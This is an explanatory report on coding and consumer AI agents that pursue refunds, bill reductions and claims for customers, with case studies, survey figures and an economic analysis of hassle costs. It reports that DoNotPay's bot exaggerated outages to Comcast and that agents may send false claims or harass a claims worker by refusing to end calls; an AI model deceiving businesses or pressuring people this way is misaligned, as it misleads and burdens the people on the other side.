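# Coding agents that negotiate refunds and bills for a customer, and how to decide which one to trust

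## How a coding agent pursues a refund

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text) that works in a loop, using a terminal for typing commands, files, a web browser and often an email account. Software companies built coding agents to write and repair programs, but people also use them for other computer work, including disputes with businesses over refunds, charges, cable bills and insurance claims. The customer describes the problem, and the agent reads the receipts and emails, looks up the business's terms, writes the complaint and answers the replies. In this role it is the customer's agent, and it deals with the business's agent, which may be a human employee or a second AI system.

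### Why a programming tool can run a dispute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's loop into three phases, in which the model gathers context, takes an action and verifies the result. The loop repeats if the task is unfinished. A model can only return text unless it has tools, which let it run a command, read the output and choose its next step accordingly, sometimes dozens of times in a row. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, it runs the test, reads the error message, finds the relevant file, edits it and runs the test again.

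Little in that loop is specific to software. *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, Anthropic's September 2025 guide for developers, explains that Anthropic gave the model a computer because programmers need one, and that a model with a computer can also read spreadsheets, search the web and do most other digital work. Finding a customer's receipt takes the same steps as the guide's worked example, an email agent that searches the inbox, downloads a PDF attachment, converts it to text and looks through the text for what the user needs.

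VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* quotes Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, who listed email clean-up and cancelling subscriptions among the uses the company had noticed for its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in telling buyers that the tool can do everything, but Willison (2026), an independent developer, reached much the same view in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, where he describes Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool.

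Disputes differ from programming in how the agent can verify its work. When programming, it can run a test as often as needed and see whether it passes, but a shop's answer depends on people and systems outside the agent's control. The agent can check that the email address is valid, that the order number matches the receipt and, later, that the money has reached the account, but it can't test whether the shop would have paid more.

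### A coffee machine that fails after 40 days

Suppose a customer pays $300 for a coffee machine and it stops working after 40 days. The shop takes returns for 30 days, so it refuses a refund and offers $60 in store credit. The customer would accept as little as $150 in cash. The shop would pay up to $220 to settle, but has no reason to tell the customer. In economics, a party's reservation value is the worst settlement it would accept, which is $150 for the customer and $220 for the shop. The bargaining range is the set of settlements both would accept, here any cash payment from $150 to $220. Even if store credit were as good as cash, the shop's offer would be $90 below this range.

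The agent should write differently depending on whether the customer's claim is an entitlement, a concession or an unfounded demand. An entitlement is money or a remedy that the business owes under the law, the contract or its own policy. A concession is money or a remedy that the business may grant but does not owe. An unfounded demand rests on a right or fact that does not exist, such as a false claim that the machine broke on day 28. The same sum could be any of the three. A customer who admits that the return window has closed and asks for half the price back as goodwill is asking for a concession, but one who insists that the shop must pay that half, with no term or law to point to, is making an unfounded demand.

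On day 40, the shop's return policy no longer entitles the customer to a refund for the coffee machine, but a manufacturer's warranty or the consumer law where the customer lives might still oblige someone to repair, replace or refund a machine that breaks so soon. The agent has to look that up. If it finds such a rule, the customer is entitled to a remedy and has little reason to bargain down to $150. Otherwise, whatever the shop pays is a concession. Agents can get this wrong and tell the customer that a concession is a right. ConsumerAffairs suggests asking the AI for links to the policies behind its answer, then checking them against the purchase date, the receipt and the terms of the transaction.

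### One dispute from instruction to report

The customer first gives the agent a mandate, which limits what it may reveal, ask for and agree to. For example, the customer might write, "Ask for the full $300, take no less than $150 in cash, refuse store credit, do not mention my minimum, and show me every message first." In a cautious arrangement, the customer approves the basis of the claim, each message before the agent sends it, and the settlement.

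MindStudio's *How to Use Claude Code to Automate Customer Service Negotiations*, a guide from a company that sells tools for building agents, recommends giving the agent a specific number as its goal, because an agent with a vague goal cannot tell when to accept. The advice is sensible, but the guide's template uses the same figure for the goal and for the amount the agent will accept. If a customer entered $150, the agent would settle for $150 even if the shop were willing to pay $220. The agent needs one figure for its opening request and another for the minimum it will accept.

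The customer also has to save the mandate outside the conversation. When a session grows long, Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation into a summary, which Anthropic warns may omit detailed instructions from the start. A new session begins without the old conversation. For a dispute that lasts weeks, the $150 minimum and the ban on store credit therefore belong in the file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of every session, alongside a running log of the case.

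Next the agent gathers the evidence. It searches the inbox for the order confirmation, notes the date and price on the invoice, and saves copies of the return policy and the warranty. If the inbox is large, it can start several helper agents that search in parallel and bring back only the relevant excerpts. It then checks the dates against the terms, tells the customer that the return window closed ten days before the fault, and explains what the warranty covers. The customer, who knows whether the machine was dropped, gives the first approval by confirming the facts and deciding whether to claim a right or ask for a favour.

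The agent drafts the email with the order number, the date of the fault and the remedy the customer wants. The second approval comes before it sends anything, because a sent email can't be taken back. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can reverse a bad edit, but these copies can't undo actions on outside systems.

Many businesses prefer a web form or a chat window. Forms are simpler than chats, which require continuous work. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* sketches an agent that reads a claim document, completes the submission in an insurer's web portal and saves the confirmation as a file. For chats, MindStudio's set-up uses a small program that controls the browser, copies the newest message from the business's agent, passes it to the model and types the model's reply into the box. The conversation ends when the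 model signals agreement, no agreement or a need for human review, or when a time limit of 30 to 45 minutes runs out. If the business's agent asks for a PIN or the last digits of a card, the program can pause for the customer to supply them. Approving every line would be slow, so the customer will probably approve the opening statement and the limits, and leave the rest to the agent.

If the shop repeats its offer of $60 in credit and then stops answering, the agent needs a way to follow up. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes two kinds of loop that suit a dispute. A time-based loop runs the same instruction at an interval, such as "check the inbox each morning for a reply from the shop". A goal-based loop keeps the agent working until a second model confirms that it has met a stated condition, or until it has used up a fixed number of attempts. The condition needs to be something the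 agent can check, such as "the refund is on the card statement", rather than "the shop has treated me fairly". Without a cap on attempts, an agent facing a firm refusal might keep writing to the shop indefinitely.

Where a scheduled task runs affects how much control the customer has. According to Anthropic's *Desktop scheduled tasks*, a task on the customer's own computer can reach local files but starts only while the app is open and the machine is awake, whereas a cloud task runs even when the computer is off. When Anthropic still called cloud tasks routines, it said they ran without approval prompts. A customer who wants to see each follow-up before it goes out should therefore have the scheduled task write drafts and give it no way to send them.

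The agent sends any cash offer of $150 or more to the customer for the third approval. If the customer approves, the agent accepts in writing, watches for the payment, and reports the amount, the form of payment, the date and the correspondence. The customer can check the report against what the agent told the shop, because Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a text file on the customer's computer.

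### Advising, drafting and acting alone

A customer may want much less help than this. *When AI agents act on behalf of customers* (Stošić, 2026), a guide published by the customer-service software company Avaya, distinguishes customers who use AI to understand a charge from those who authorize it to pursue the matter with the provider. Drafting falls between the two. An advising agent explains the shop's return policy and suggests what to ask for, and the customer does the rest. A drafting agent finds the receipt and writes the email, but the customer sends it. An agent that acts alone sends the email, answers the reply and perhaps accepts an offer, within any limits the customer has set.

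ChatPRD's *Automate Product Returns and Refunds Using Claude Cowork*, a page from a vendor of writing software, gives a clear example of an agent drafting a refund request. Nicole Forsgren gave the agent a photograph of trousers that had worn through and asked it to write to the clothing company J.Crew for a refund. The agent had to search her email for the receipt, extract the order details and write the request. The page leaves the user to send the request after checking that the receipt matches a real transaction and that the draft makes no claim about the defect the user cannot support.

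The same software can draft or act alone, depending on its permission settings. In the current default mode of Claude Code, a classifier reviews most actions in the background instead of asking the user. Consumer agents offer the same loop to people who don't use a terminal. Cowork, the product that Forsgren used, is built on the same foundations as Claude Code. The user chooses a folder and the services it can access, and Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says it will ask before any significant action. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT dots on September 29, 2026. Avaya's *How Much Would You Let AI Do for You?* says a dot takes on continuing responsibilities, works between conversations and contacts the user when a decision needs their judgment.

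A coding agent that works in text needs speech recognition, a synthetic voice and a telephone connection before it can call a shop, so most customers who want a call made will turn to a service that already has them, such as Meta's assistant Muse. According to *Meta's Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* in Tom's Guide, the user states the task, and Muse identifies the business, finds the number and selects the details to pass on. It then dials, works through the menu and waits on hold. These steps match the coding agent's loop, but use a phone line instead of a terminal. The feature requires a subscription, which starts at $20 a month, and can call only businesses in the United States, many of which hang up on it. Genspark, Google, Instinct Concierge and CALL-E also offer calling agents.

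### How many people delegate

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many customers now take advice from AI about service problems, but far fewer let it handle the whole problem. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises company executives, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business buyers in February and March and named no outside sponsor. When resolving a service issue, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot as the company's own chatbot, and use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. In a later release, Gartner (2026) reported that 7% of customers had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service interaction. If both figures come from the same survey, roughly one customer in five had used an outside tool.

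Gartner also found that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them, but its examples are bookings, document submissions and account updates, not refunds. Avaya's *When Customers Send AI Assistants, Who Finishes the Job?* points out that customers who prefer ChatGPT to a company's chatbot have not necessarily had ChatGPT contact the company.

Capacity, which sells customer-service automation, asked 1,000 US consumers about their use of AI. ConsumerAffairs reports that 55% had used AI to help with a service request and 35% had used an AI agent to handle one at least once (49% among Gen Z and millennials). Only 14% would trust an agent to complete an entire interaction. Another 21% would let it reach a human representative and then take over themselves, and 26% would not delegate any of the interaction. The 35% and 14% figures are compatible if most people who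 have used an agent gave it only part of the job. Some respondents may also have counted an ordinary chatbot as an agent, which would make the 35% too high.

The most direct evidence on refunds comes from Avaya's own survey of 558 US adults from an online panel, conducted in September 2026. In *What Your Customers Really Think About AI Agency*, 41% said that they would authorize AI in advance to initiate a refund "when eligible", and 8% would do so for a purchase within a spending limit. The refund question covered only money that customers were entitled to, so someone who agreed might still want to handle the bargaining over a broken coffee machine themselves. When Avaya asked more generally how much control people wanted, 33% preferred to approve every action, 20% preferred to set rules or limits, 22% would not let AI act for them at all, and fewer than 1% chose to leave the decisions to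 it.

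## What agents have obtained from businesses, and where they failed

One of the earliest public accounts of an AI system bargaining with a business dates from December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. DoNotPay, a company that sold bots for contesting parking tickets and cancelling subscriptions, connected ChatGPT to the cable company Comcast's customer-service chat. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Negotiate Comcast Bills Down For You* describes a video in which a DoNotPay engineer asks the bot to lower the internet bill but keep the current plan. The bot clicked through the menu until a human employee joined the chat. Boing Boing's *Watch this AI negotiate a Comcast bill reduction* (2022) reprints the message the bot then sent, complaining of two outages in the past 30 days and saying the customer had lost wages and contracts as a result. Comcast gave a discount worth $120 a year.

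That figure comes from Joshua Browder, the chief executive of DoNotPay, and the customer was an engineer who worked for him. Browder admitted that the bot had exaggerated the outages and sent a placeholder where an email address belonged. BGR's *This Polite Chatbot Managed To Get A Comcast Subscriber A Discount* claimed that the bot could get a better deal from Comcast than readers ever could. Browder's post doesn't support that comparison, because it doesn't show what Comcast would have offered the engineer without the bot.

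### How to measure what an agent gains

An agent has helped only if the customer ends up better off than they would have been without it. The gain due to the agent is therefore a difference between two outcomes, each net of what it cost the customer:

gain = (settlement with the agent − fees − value of the customer's time) − (settlement alone − value of the customer's time alone)

Suppose the agent gets $180 in cash for the coffee machine. The subscription costs $20 for the month, and the customer spends an hour writing the mandate and approving messages. If the customer values that hour at $20, $140 remains after subtracting the subscription and their time. How much they gain by using the agent depends on what they would otherwise have done.

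| What the customer would have done alone | Net result alone | Gain due to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Given up | $0 | $140 |
| Got $150 after three hours of emails | $90 | $50 |
| Got $180 after one hour of emails | $160 | −$20 |

The agent obtains $180 in every row, but in the last row the customer would have done better without it. Most public reports give only the settlement or how much the bill fell. In the Comcast case, if the company takes $10 a month off the bill of anyone who complains, the bot saved its user only a few minutes.

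### A hospital bill and an airline refund

The largest reduction in any of these cases was on a hospital bill. Matt Rosenberg's brother-in-law, whose health insurance had lapsed, died of a heart attack in June 2025, and a hospital in Ventura, California, charged $195,628 for four hours of treatment. According to Rosenberg's account, excerpted in Briefly's *I used Claude to negotiate $163,000 off a family member's hospital bill*, the first bill listed only categories of charges, not procedures. He pressed the hospital for the standard billing codes and gave them to Claude. Claude found that the hospital had charged for a master procedure and again for each of its components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Grieving family uses AI chatbot to cut hospital bill*. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, would have refused to pay these duplicate charges, which came to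 about $100,000.

Claude advised the family, who did the negotiating themselves. Tom's Hardware puts the final bill at $33,000, while Moneywise says $37,000. The story relies on Rosenberg's own account. A journalist who covers medical costs repeated it in An Arm and a Leg's *I'm getting cautiously AI-curious*, but told readers he had done no reporting of his own on it.

Some hospital bills have also dropped sharply without AI. In 2018 Drew Calver, a heart-attack patient in Texas, owed $109,000 after his insurer had paid its share. The balance fell to $782 within days of a story about it by NPR and Kaiser Health News, according to MPR News' *The amazing, disappearing hospital bill* (2018). KFF Health News' *A Billing Expert Saved Big After Finding an Incorrect Charge* describes how Sunita Kalsariya, who manages a medical practice's billing, found that a hospital had charged her family nearly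 $7,000 for a procedure it hadn't performed. She needed more than a year to get the bill reduced, during which the debt went to collections and she complained to the Illinois attorney general.

Calver had the press on his side, and Kalsariya had professional knowledge. Claude probably gave Rosenberg's family some of that knowledge, so it seems likely to have saved them money. It probably saved them less than the full $163,000, though, because the hospital might have dropped part of that sum for any family that insisted on an itemized bill.

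*AI Hack 673 Negotiating with ChatGPT Riding Shotgun*, published by Residential Systems, describes another case of AI as an adviser, in the writer's chat with JetBlue about a delayed flight. ChatGPT drafted a series of replies for the writer to use, each firmer than the last. The final one asked the airline to put its refusal in writing for a complaint to the US Department of Transportation. After a few minutes' silence, JetBlue refunded the full fare to the writer's card. ChatGPT helped by supplying the rule and wording the demand. If federal rules required a refund, as ChatGPT claimed, the writer was already entitled to the money, and a customer who knew the rule might have got it just as quickly without ChatGPT.

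### Car prices

Car buying, though not a dispute, has produced more data on agents acting alone than any other field. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps. Mason, a technology blogger, reports that Aaron Stuyvenberg used it, then called MoltBot, to buy a car. Stuyvenberg told the agent to look up fair prices on Reddit and then contact eight to ten dealers. OpenClaw Hunt's *AI Car Negotiation Agent* (2026), an unsigned community post that appears to describe the same purchase, says the agent played the dealers against each other and took $4,200 off the price. The method is plausible, since a buyer with several written offers can show each dealer the lowest. But the figure has no named source, and a buyer who emailed ten dealers personally might have saved as much with an evening or two of work.

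CarEdge sells a similar service, in which an AI agent emails and texts dealers for the buyer. In September 2025 its chief executive said the agent saved users more than $1,000 and about five hours on average. Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) printed that claim and a testimonial from a buyer who paid $5,000 less than the sticker price for a Corvette.

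Seven months later, CarEdge (2026) published much less flattering statistics of its own, covering 5,629 sessions from July 2025 to April 8, 2026. Dealers replied in only 7% of them. CarEdge could calculate a saving only where a dealer had quoted more than one price for the same vehicle, which happened in 101 negotiations. Of those, 64 saved nothing and 37 saved an average of $7,958. The total saved was roughly $294,500, or about $52 per session across all 5,629 sessions.

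The $52 figure may be too low, because a buyer whose dealer made one good offer counts as having saved nothing. It could also be too high, because CarEdge subtracts the final quote from the highest one, so a dealer who opens with an inflated price and then drops to the usual one produces a large "saving". Some of the other figures are hard to believe. CarEdge credits the agent with saving 636,960 hours, or 113 hours per session, but its chief executive gave Fortune a figure of five hours. In September the company said customers had used the agent more than 10,000 times, nearly twice the later count. The statistics come from a copy of the company's website that developers use for testing, so some of these oddities may be errors.

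Even so, CarEdge deserves some credit for counting the unsuccessful sessions. Its page advertises the average saving among "wins", but readers can also find out how rare the wins were. Persistence made little consistent difference, although the page presents it as the agent's great advantage. Negotiations of four or more rounds saved $7 more on average than those that stopped at two.

### The consumer agents of autumn 2026

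A group of agents for people who don't use a terminal appeared in autumn 2026. One of them is Fo, from a company called Wajo. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Megan Roszak, a business founder and mother of twins, says that Fo handled her returns to the online marketplaces Poshmark and Etsy and got her $250 back. She used to let such returns go because they were annoying, and she says she would have received nothing without the agent. Few other customers' accounts include that comparison. If she is right, she gained close to $250, minus Wajo's charge and the time she spent on instructions. Fo didn't need to bargain well to get the refunds, because the sellers had presumably already agreed to accept the returns.

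Another user, Kevin Newman, told CBS News that Fo searched his email and found money he was owed, including a $60 claim from a settlement with Time Warner. Here too, the user would probably have recovered nothing without the agent, since people don't pursue claims they have forgotten or never heard of. Newman also estimated that Fo had saved him 2,800 hours, which would be 70 weeks of full-time work. That estimate includes finding advertising leads for his business, so it can't be compared with the $60.

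Meta's agent, Muse, has far more users, over 10 million by the company's count. Meta reports that Muse cut a cable bill by $85 a month. A columnist's experience, described in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, suggests that some of a saving like this may not come from negotiation. Muse found a similar but cheaper plan from the columnist's existing internet provider, then offered to phone the provider and ask for the retention team, the staff who can grant discounts to customers who threaten to leave. Finding the plan was useful, but a customer could switch to it without the call, so negotiating would save them only whatever the retention team took off that plan's price.

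Muse has made phone calls for paying users since November 12, 2026. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) gives the example of a call to a Volvo dealership, posted by Matt Schlicht, who works for Meta. Muse waited on hold for 15 minutes and found out when the next service appointment was available. No money was at stake, but Muse saved Schlicht the wait, which is a gain under the definition above even if anyone willing to wait could have made the call.

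There is less evidence about the other agents that make calls. Elon Musk announced on October 25 that Grok Bot, the agent from his company xAI, can phone a business, make a request and send back a summary. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* gives disputing a cable bill as an example of a call it could take over. Engadget says that Instinct has added a feature called Concierge, which the company intends for more complex calls. These sources describe the products but don't include a customer-confirmed refund for either one.

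The evidence on insurance is weaker still. On October 12 Meta introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it said could help people navigate a claim, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Sends Its AI Agent After Denied Insurance Claims*. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* mentions an actual case in which an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurer. The insurer then reopened an investigation, which does not guarantee payment.

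### Calls that stall, and the people who finish them

An agent can fail before it starts to negotiate. CBS News reports that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned agents from conducting transactions for consumers. Other businesses hang up when they realize the caller is a machine, which Tom's Guide found to be common with Muse. The customer then has to make the call after already spending time instructing the agent.

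Agents also get stuck on tasks that people find easy. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*, collects examples from the heads of three companies that sell agents or support for them. Meghan Joyce of Duckbill says that agents tend to stall when a task involves a phone call, such as making a doctor's appointment or booking a sofa cleaning. Marissa Mayer of Dazzle AI describes a customer who was replacing a roof and a broken window while shopping for a glass tabletop. The agent confused the two pieces of glass and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. Dazzle's software flagged the problem, and a person fixed it in seconds.

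All three companies now use people to finish such jobs. Wajo has assistants on call for businesses that have no website or block agents, and they also solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Duckbill lets other companies' agents pass it a task, which it divides into small steps for contract workers. Firms that sell human help have a reason to say that agents need it, but human callers are expensive, and Wajo would have little reason to pay them if Fo could finish the calls itself. Wajo's founder, Shivani Poddar, told CBS News that people use Fo to track down lost luggage and negotiate healthcare costs, and that the systems handling such negotiations are "still very hybrid".

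Human help makes it harder to tell what an agent has obtained by itself. If Fo prepares a case and a Wajo employee negotiates a discount with the hospital, the customer has gained from the service, but the result is weak evidence of how well a coding agent would do alone.

Duckbill also sells dispute calls directly to consumers. Duckbill's *Stop fighting customer service. Let us* lists a $487 airline refund after two hours of calls, a $1,200 insurance claim approved on appeal, and a cable bill cut from $180 to $110 a month for a year, saving $840. These examples suggest what a persistent caller might get, but they all come from the company, and the page omits the fee and the hours spent on most of them.

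### Why the successes look so common

Duckbill claims an 89% success rate on disputed claims and more than $2.1 million in refunds and credits. It doesn't say how many claims the rate covers or whether partial refunds count as successes. It could also have reached 89% by turning away weak cases. In its guide to chat negotiation, MindStudio promises success in 60–80% of fee-waiver requests, 30–50% of requests for a lower rate and 70–85% of subscription refunds within the refund window, but it offers no data for these ranges. MindStudio also says that companies frequently waive charges for customers who ask. If so, an agent could succeed 70% of the time and still save its user only the effort of asking.

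Individual stories have a different problem, because customers who win are more likely to post about it. Suppose 1,000 customers use agents in disputes and 100 get money back. If one winner in five posts and one loser in a hundred does, readers will see 20 successes and 9 failures, and would conclude that agents succeed about 70% of the time instead of 10%. Journalists then choose the most striking of the 20 successes. The real proportions are unknown, but the contrast between the Corvette testimonial and CarEdge's 7% reply rate suggests that the distortion can be large.

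Agents can also help by disputing refusals that customers would otherwise accept, a benefit that success stories tend to miss. Such an agent could produce a gain even if it bargained no better than its user. In the Capacity survey reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI help you in your encounters with customer service?*, 58% of consumers said they would be more likely to push back with AI after a business refused them. People are poor at predicting what they will do, though. In the same survey, 44% had seen AI give information that contradicted a company's representative or policy, so some of the extra disputes may be over money the business doesn't owe.

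### The trial that would settle it

A randomized trial could measure what these reports leave out. A researcher would recruit people who already have a dispute with a business and record the amount, the business and the basis of each claim. The researcher would then randomly assign each dispute to an agent, the customer, or a human service such as Duckbill's callers. Without random assignment, the groups would differ from the start; people who hire an agent, for example, may have larger claims or less patience than people who write their own emails.

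The researcher would have to count every dispute in the group to which it was randomly assigned. If a customer handling a dispute alone gave up, or an agent's call ended in a hang-up, the dispute would count as $0. After perhaps 90 days, the researcher would add up the money customers had actually received, then subtract fees and the value of the time they had spent. The researcher would also have to record whether a human assistant had stepped in, so that the trial did not credit the agent with the assistant's work.

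A handful of cases would be too few, because dispute results vary so much. Suppose net results have a standard deviation of $150, and a study needs an 80% chance of detecting a $30 difference between two groups at the 5% significance level. The standard formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 150² ÷ 30², or about 390 disputes per group and nearly 1,200 across three groups. Studies of car purchases or hospital bills, where a few cases are worth tens of thousands of dollars, would need many more.

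None of the companies or researchers mentioned here appears to have published such a trial, although a firm with Meta's 10 million users could easily find enough disputes. The closest is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which 69 employees each received a $100 budget and had Claude buy and sell goods for them. The employees then carried out the deals. Because Claude represented both buyer and seller, the experiment does not directly measure how an agent would do against a shop's refund desk, or what the same people would have obtained without an agent.

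## Why refunds are hard to get, and what changes when asking costs almost nothing

A customer who knows that a business owes them $60 may still decide not to ask for it. Asking takes time, and the business may refuse anyway. The time, effort and irritation of pursuing a claim make up its hassle cost, which economists usually express in money. A claim is worth pursuing only if

chance of success × sum claimed > hassle cost

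Suppose a $60 claim has a 40% chance of success, and the customer expects to spend two and a half hours on it, at $20 an hour. The claim is worth $24 on average but costs $50 to pursue, so the customer drops it. If the customer already pays for an agent, giving it instructions might take six minutes, which cuts the hassle cost to $2 and makes the claim worth pursuing. At the same 40% chance, the smallest sum worth claiming falls from $125 to $5. The $300 paid for the coffee machine is above both figures, so many buyers would pursue it without help. Agents make more difference to late fees, missing parcels and small overcharges.

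Real customers rarely know their chances, and the hassle comes in stages. *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, describes one author's attempt to get a refund from an airline after a cancelled flight. The airline had promised to pay automatically but didn't. The author phoned, heard that the wait would exceed two hours, and gave up for the night. The next day an automated phone agent failed to understand the request and hung up. A ten-minute chat led to a promise that the airline didn't keep, and a second chat of 22 minutes led to the refund. All this took about an hour, and a customer with a cheaper ticket could reasonably have stopped at any of those points.

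### Hassle as a filter

Economists have long studied hassle as a screening device, a way to get people to sort themselves. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that a government can sometimes direct aid to the people who need it most by making it tiresome to obtain, since those who need it less won't bother. Dukes and Zhu (2019) applied a similar idea to call centres in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*. In their model, the first employee can offer only a small payment, and a customer who wants more must go through more hassle to reach a manager. The business saves money because customers with minor or illegitimate complaints stop early.

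The rule above shows how this works for a $60 claim:

| Chance of success | Average value | Hassle cost $80 | Hassle cost $50 | Hassle cost $20 | Agent, $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $54 | Dropped | Pursued | Pursued | Pursued |
| 40% | $24 | Dropped | Dropped | Pursued | Pursued |
| 5% | $3 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Pursued |

If every customer had a hassle cost of $50, customers would pursue only the strong claim, and the hassle would filter claims as a business would want. But hassle costs vary between people. A nurse on long shifts with a hassle cost of $80 drops a claim that would almost certainly succeed, while someone with a free afternoon and a hassle cost of $20 pursues a doubtful one.

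There is some evidence that hassle can deter people with valid claims. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closure of US Social Security offices that had helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of recipients fell by 16%, so the closures disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. Disability benefits are very different from refunds, but the result is a reason to doubt that the customers who give up are mainly those with bad claims.

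In the agent's column the filter has gone. Even a claim with a 5% chance of success is worth sending.

### What businesses keep when customers give up

Some of the hassle comes from old software and paper forms, but some is deliberate. Groundwork Collaborative cites a judge's finding that the radio company SiriusXM made customers speak to an employee, and sit through as many as five offers, before they could cancel. A US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, alleged that Comerica Bank intentionally dropped calls before customers reached a representative. According to the same regulator, Toyota's lending arm told its hotline staff to keep promoting products until a caller had asked three times to cancel, at which point the staff explained that cancelling required a written request.

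The group also writes that harder cancellation can raise a company's revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the product. It cites *Selling Subscriptions* (2023) by Einav, Klopack and Mahoney. Mahoney also co-wrote the Groundwork report. *Selling Subscriptions* examines what subscribers did when a payment card was replaced and they had to decide again whether to continue, so its estimate reflects forgetting more than obstruction. An agent that lists its user's subscriptions every month would also reduce this revenue, without having to negotiate.

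Suppose a business owes $60 to each of 1,000 customers, but only 200 ask for a refund and half of those get it. Each request costs the business $6 to handle. Agents then raise the number who ask to 900, and half still get the refund.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who ask | 200 | 900 |
| Refunds paid | $6,000 | $27,000 |
| Handling | $1,200 | $5,400 |
| Total cost to the business | $7,200 | $32,400 |

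The business's costs rise by $25,200, even though it always owed the full $60,000. Automating the refund desk would save only part of the handling cost. TechTarget's *AI should remove friction, not agents, from contact centers* reports a Gartner forecast that resolving a problem with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which could be more than the cost of using some outsourced employees.

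The most often quoted figure for the whole American economy is Groundwork's estimate that such annoyances cost families at least $165 billion a year. Groundwork used a government survey of how Americans spend their days to approximate the time spent on each activity, then multiplied that time by average hourly earnings. It added outside estimates, by far the largest of which was the White House Council of Economic Advisers' figure of $90 billion a year for ten kinds of junk fee.

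Very little of the total concerns refunds. Groundwork Collaborative's *Report Shows ‘Annoyance Economy’ Rips Off Consumers for $165 Billion Annually* puts health care at $41 billion and spam and robocalls at over $32 billion. With the junk fees, that makes about $163 billion. An itemized list on the website ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle attributes most of the rest to time spent waiting for government services, at $1.6 billion, and has no entry for seeking refunds from shops or airlines. Agents might well shorten calls to health insurers, which account for $21.6 billion on that list, but $165 billion is the wrong figure for the money agents could recover.

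### Whether customers as a group would gain

It seems obvious that customers gain if asking becomes cheap. The argument needs five premises:

1. Many customers give up valid claims because asking costs too much.
2. Agents make asking cheap, so more of these customers will ask.
3. Businesses will go on paying claims on the present terms, and won't recover the money through higher prices.
4. Customers who don't use an agent will be no worse off.
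5. Most of the additional claims will be valid.

People clearly give up valid claims, although nobody seems to have counted how many refunds are lost this way. Some customers give up because they correctly suspect that they have no case. But Groundwork cites a 2019 survey in which one in four respondents had delayed or gone without health care because of an administrative task, which at least suggests that paperwork stops people with real needs.

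Agents will make it easy to ask for a refund only as long as businesses let them. A shop can require a phone call, a photograph or an identity check that the agent can't complete, and asking becomes a hassle for the customer again.

The premise about terms and prices is the weakest of the five. A business can rewrite its return policy for future sales and stop granting concessions whenever it likes, though it can't cancel a customer's legal entitlements. The coffee-machine shop might be willing to pay $220 only because few customers press it that far. If every owner of a failed machine had an agent that did, the shop might well offer no more than $60 in credit.

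The business could also raise prices. Suppose the 1,000 customers in the table are among 10,000 buyers, and the business recovers the whole $25,200 by charging each buyer $2.52 more. Customers receive $21,000 more in refunds but pay $25,200 more in prices. Their time costs fall, say from $4,000 (200 people at $20 each) to $1,800 (900 agent claims at $2). Overall they are $2,000 worse off, because handling 700 more claims adds $4,200 to prices and customers save only $2,200 in time. If a contact cost $3 instead of $6, customers would roughly break even.

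This calculation assumes that the business passes on every cent to its customers, which competition may prevent. It also counts a dollar the same no matter who gets it. Customers who give up are in effect subsidizing lower prices for everyone else, and many people would think it fairer for the refund to reach the person who is due it, even if prices rise slightly. If the business expects 900 claims that it knows are valid, it can also avoid the handling cost entirely by refunding the money before anyone asks.

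Customers without agents could easily end up worse off. To hold its refunds at $6,000, the business would have to approve only 100 of the 900 claims, or one in nine. A $60 claim would then be worth $6.67 on average. An agent would still send it, but a person who values the hassle of asking at $20 would not, so people who write their own emails would drop out first. Those who still write may also wait longer, because agents' claims are in the same queue.

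Some of the new claims may be false. If a claim costs $2 to send, it pays to send even a false one with a 5% chance of success. An agent can do this without intending fraud, by misreading a policy or by exaggerating, as DoNotPay's bot did to Comcast. The harm depends on what the business can check. It can compare a claim that a parcel never arrived with the courier's record in seconds, at almost no cost. It is much harder to establish whether the customer dropped the coffee machine, so I expect businesses to become stricter about claims of that kind.

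### Volume, fraud and passwords

Businesses are worried about these agents. In *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, Birnbaum (2026), an executive in the customer-service software industry, compares a surge of agents to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with so many requests that it stops working. Each request may be legitimate, but the volume overwhelms the staff. He also warns that agents will find every ambiguous phrase in a refund policy and exploit it thousands of times. Some of these "loopholes", however, are promises the business made that few customers had read closely enough to use.

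An insurance claims worker in California gets several calls each shift from the same AI agent, which works for a law firm specializing in accidents, according to Newmoney, a Greek business site retelling a Business Insider report. The agent asks whether the airbags opened or which garage should repair the car. When she can't answer, it grows more insistent and says it will stay on the line until she connects it to a colleague. No colleague ever comes on, and she has to stay on the line until the agent ends the call. Her employer uses a separate AI system to grade her empathy, and it can mark her down for being unhelpful to the agent. She often corrects those grades by hand.

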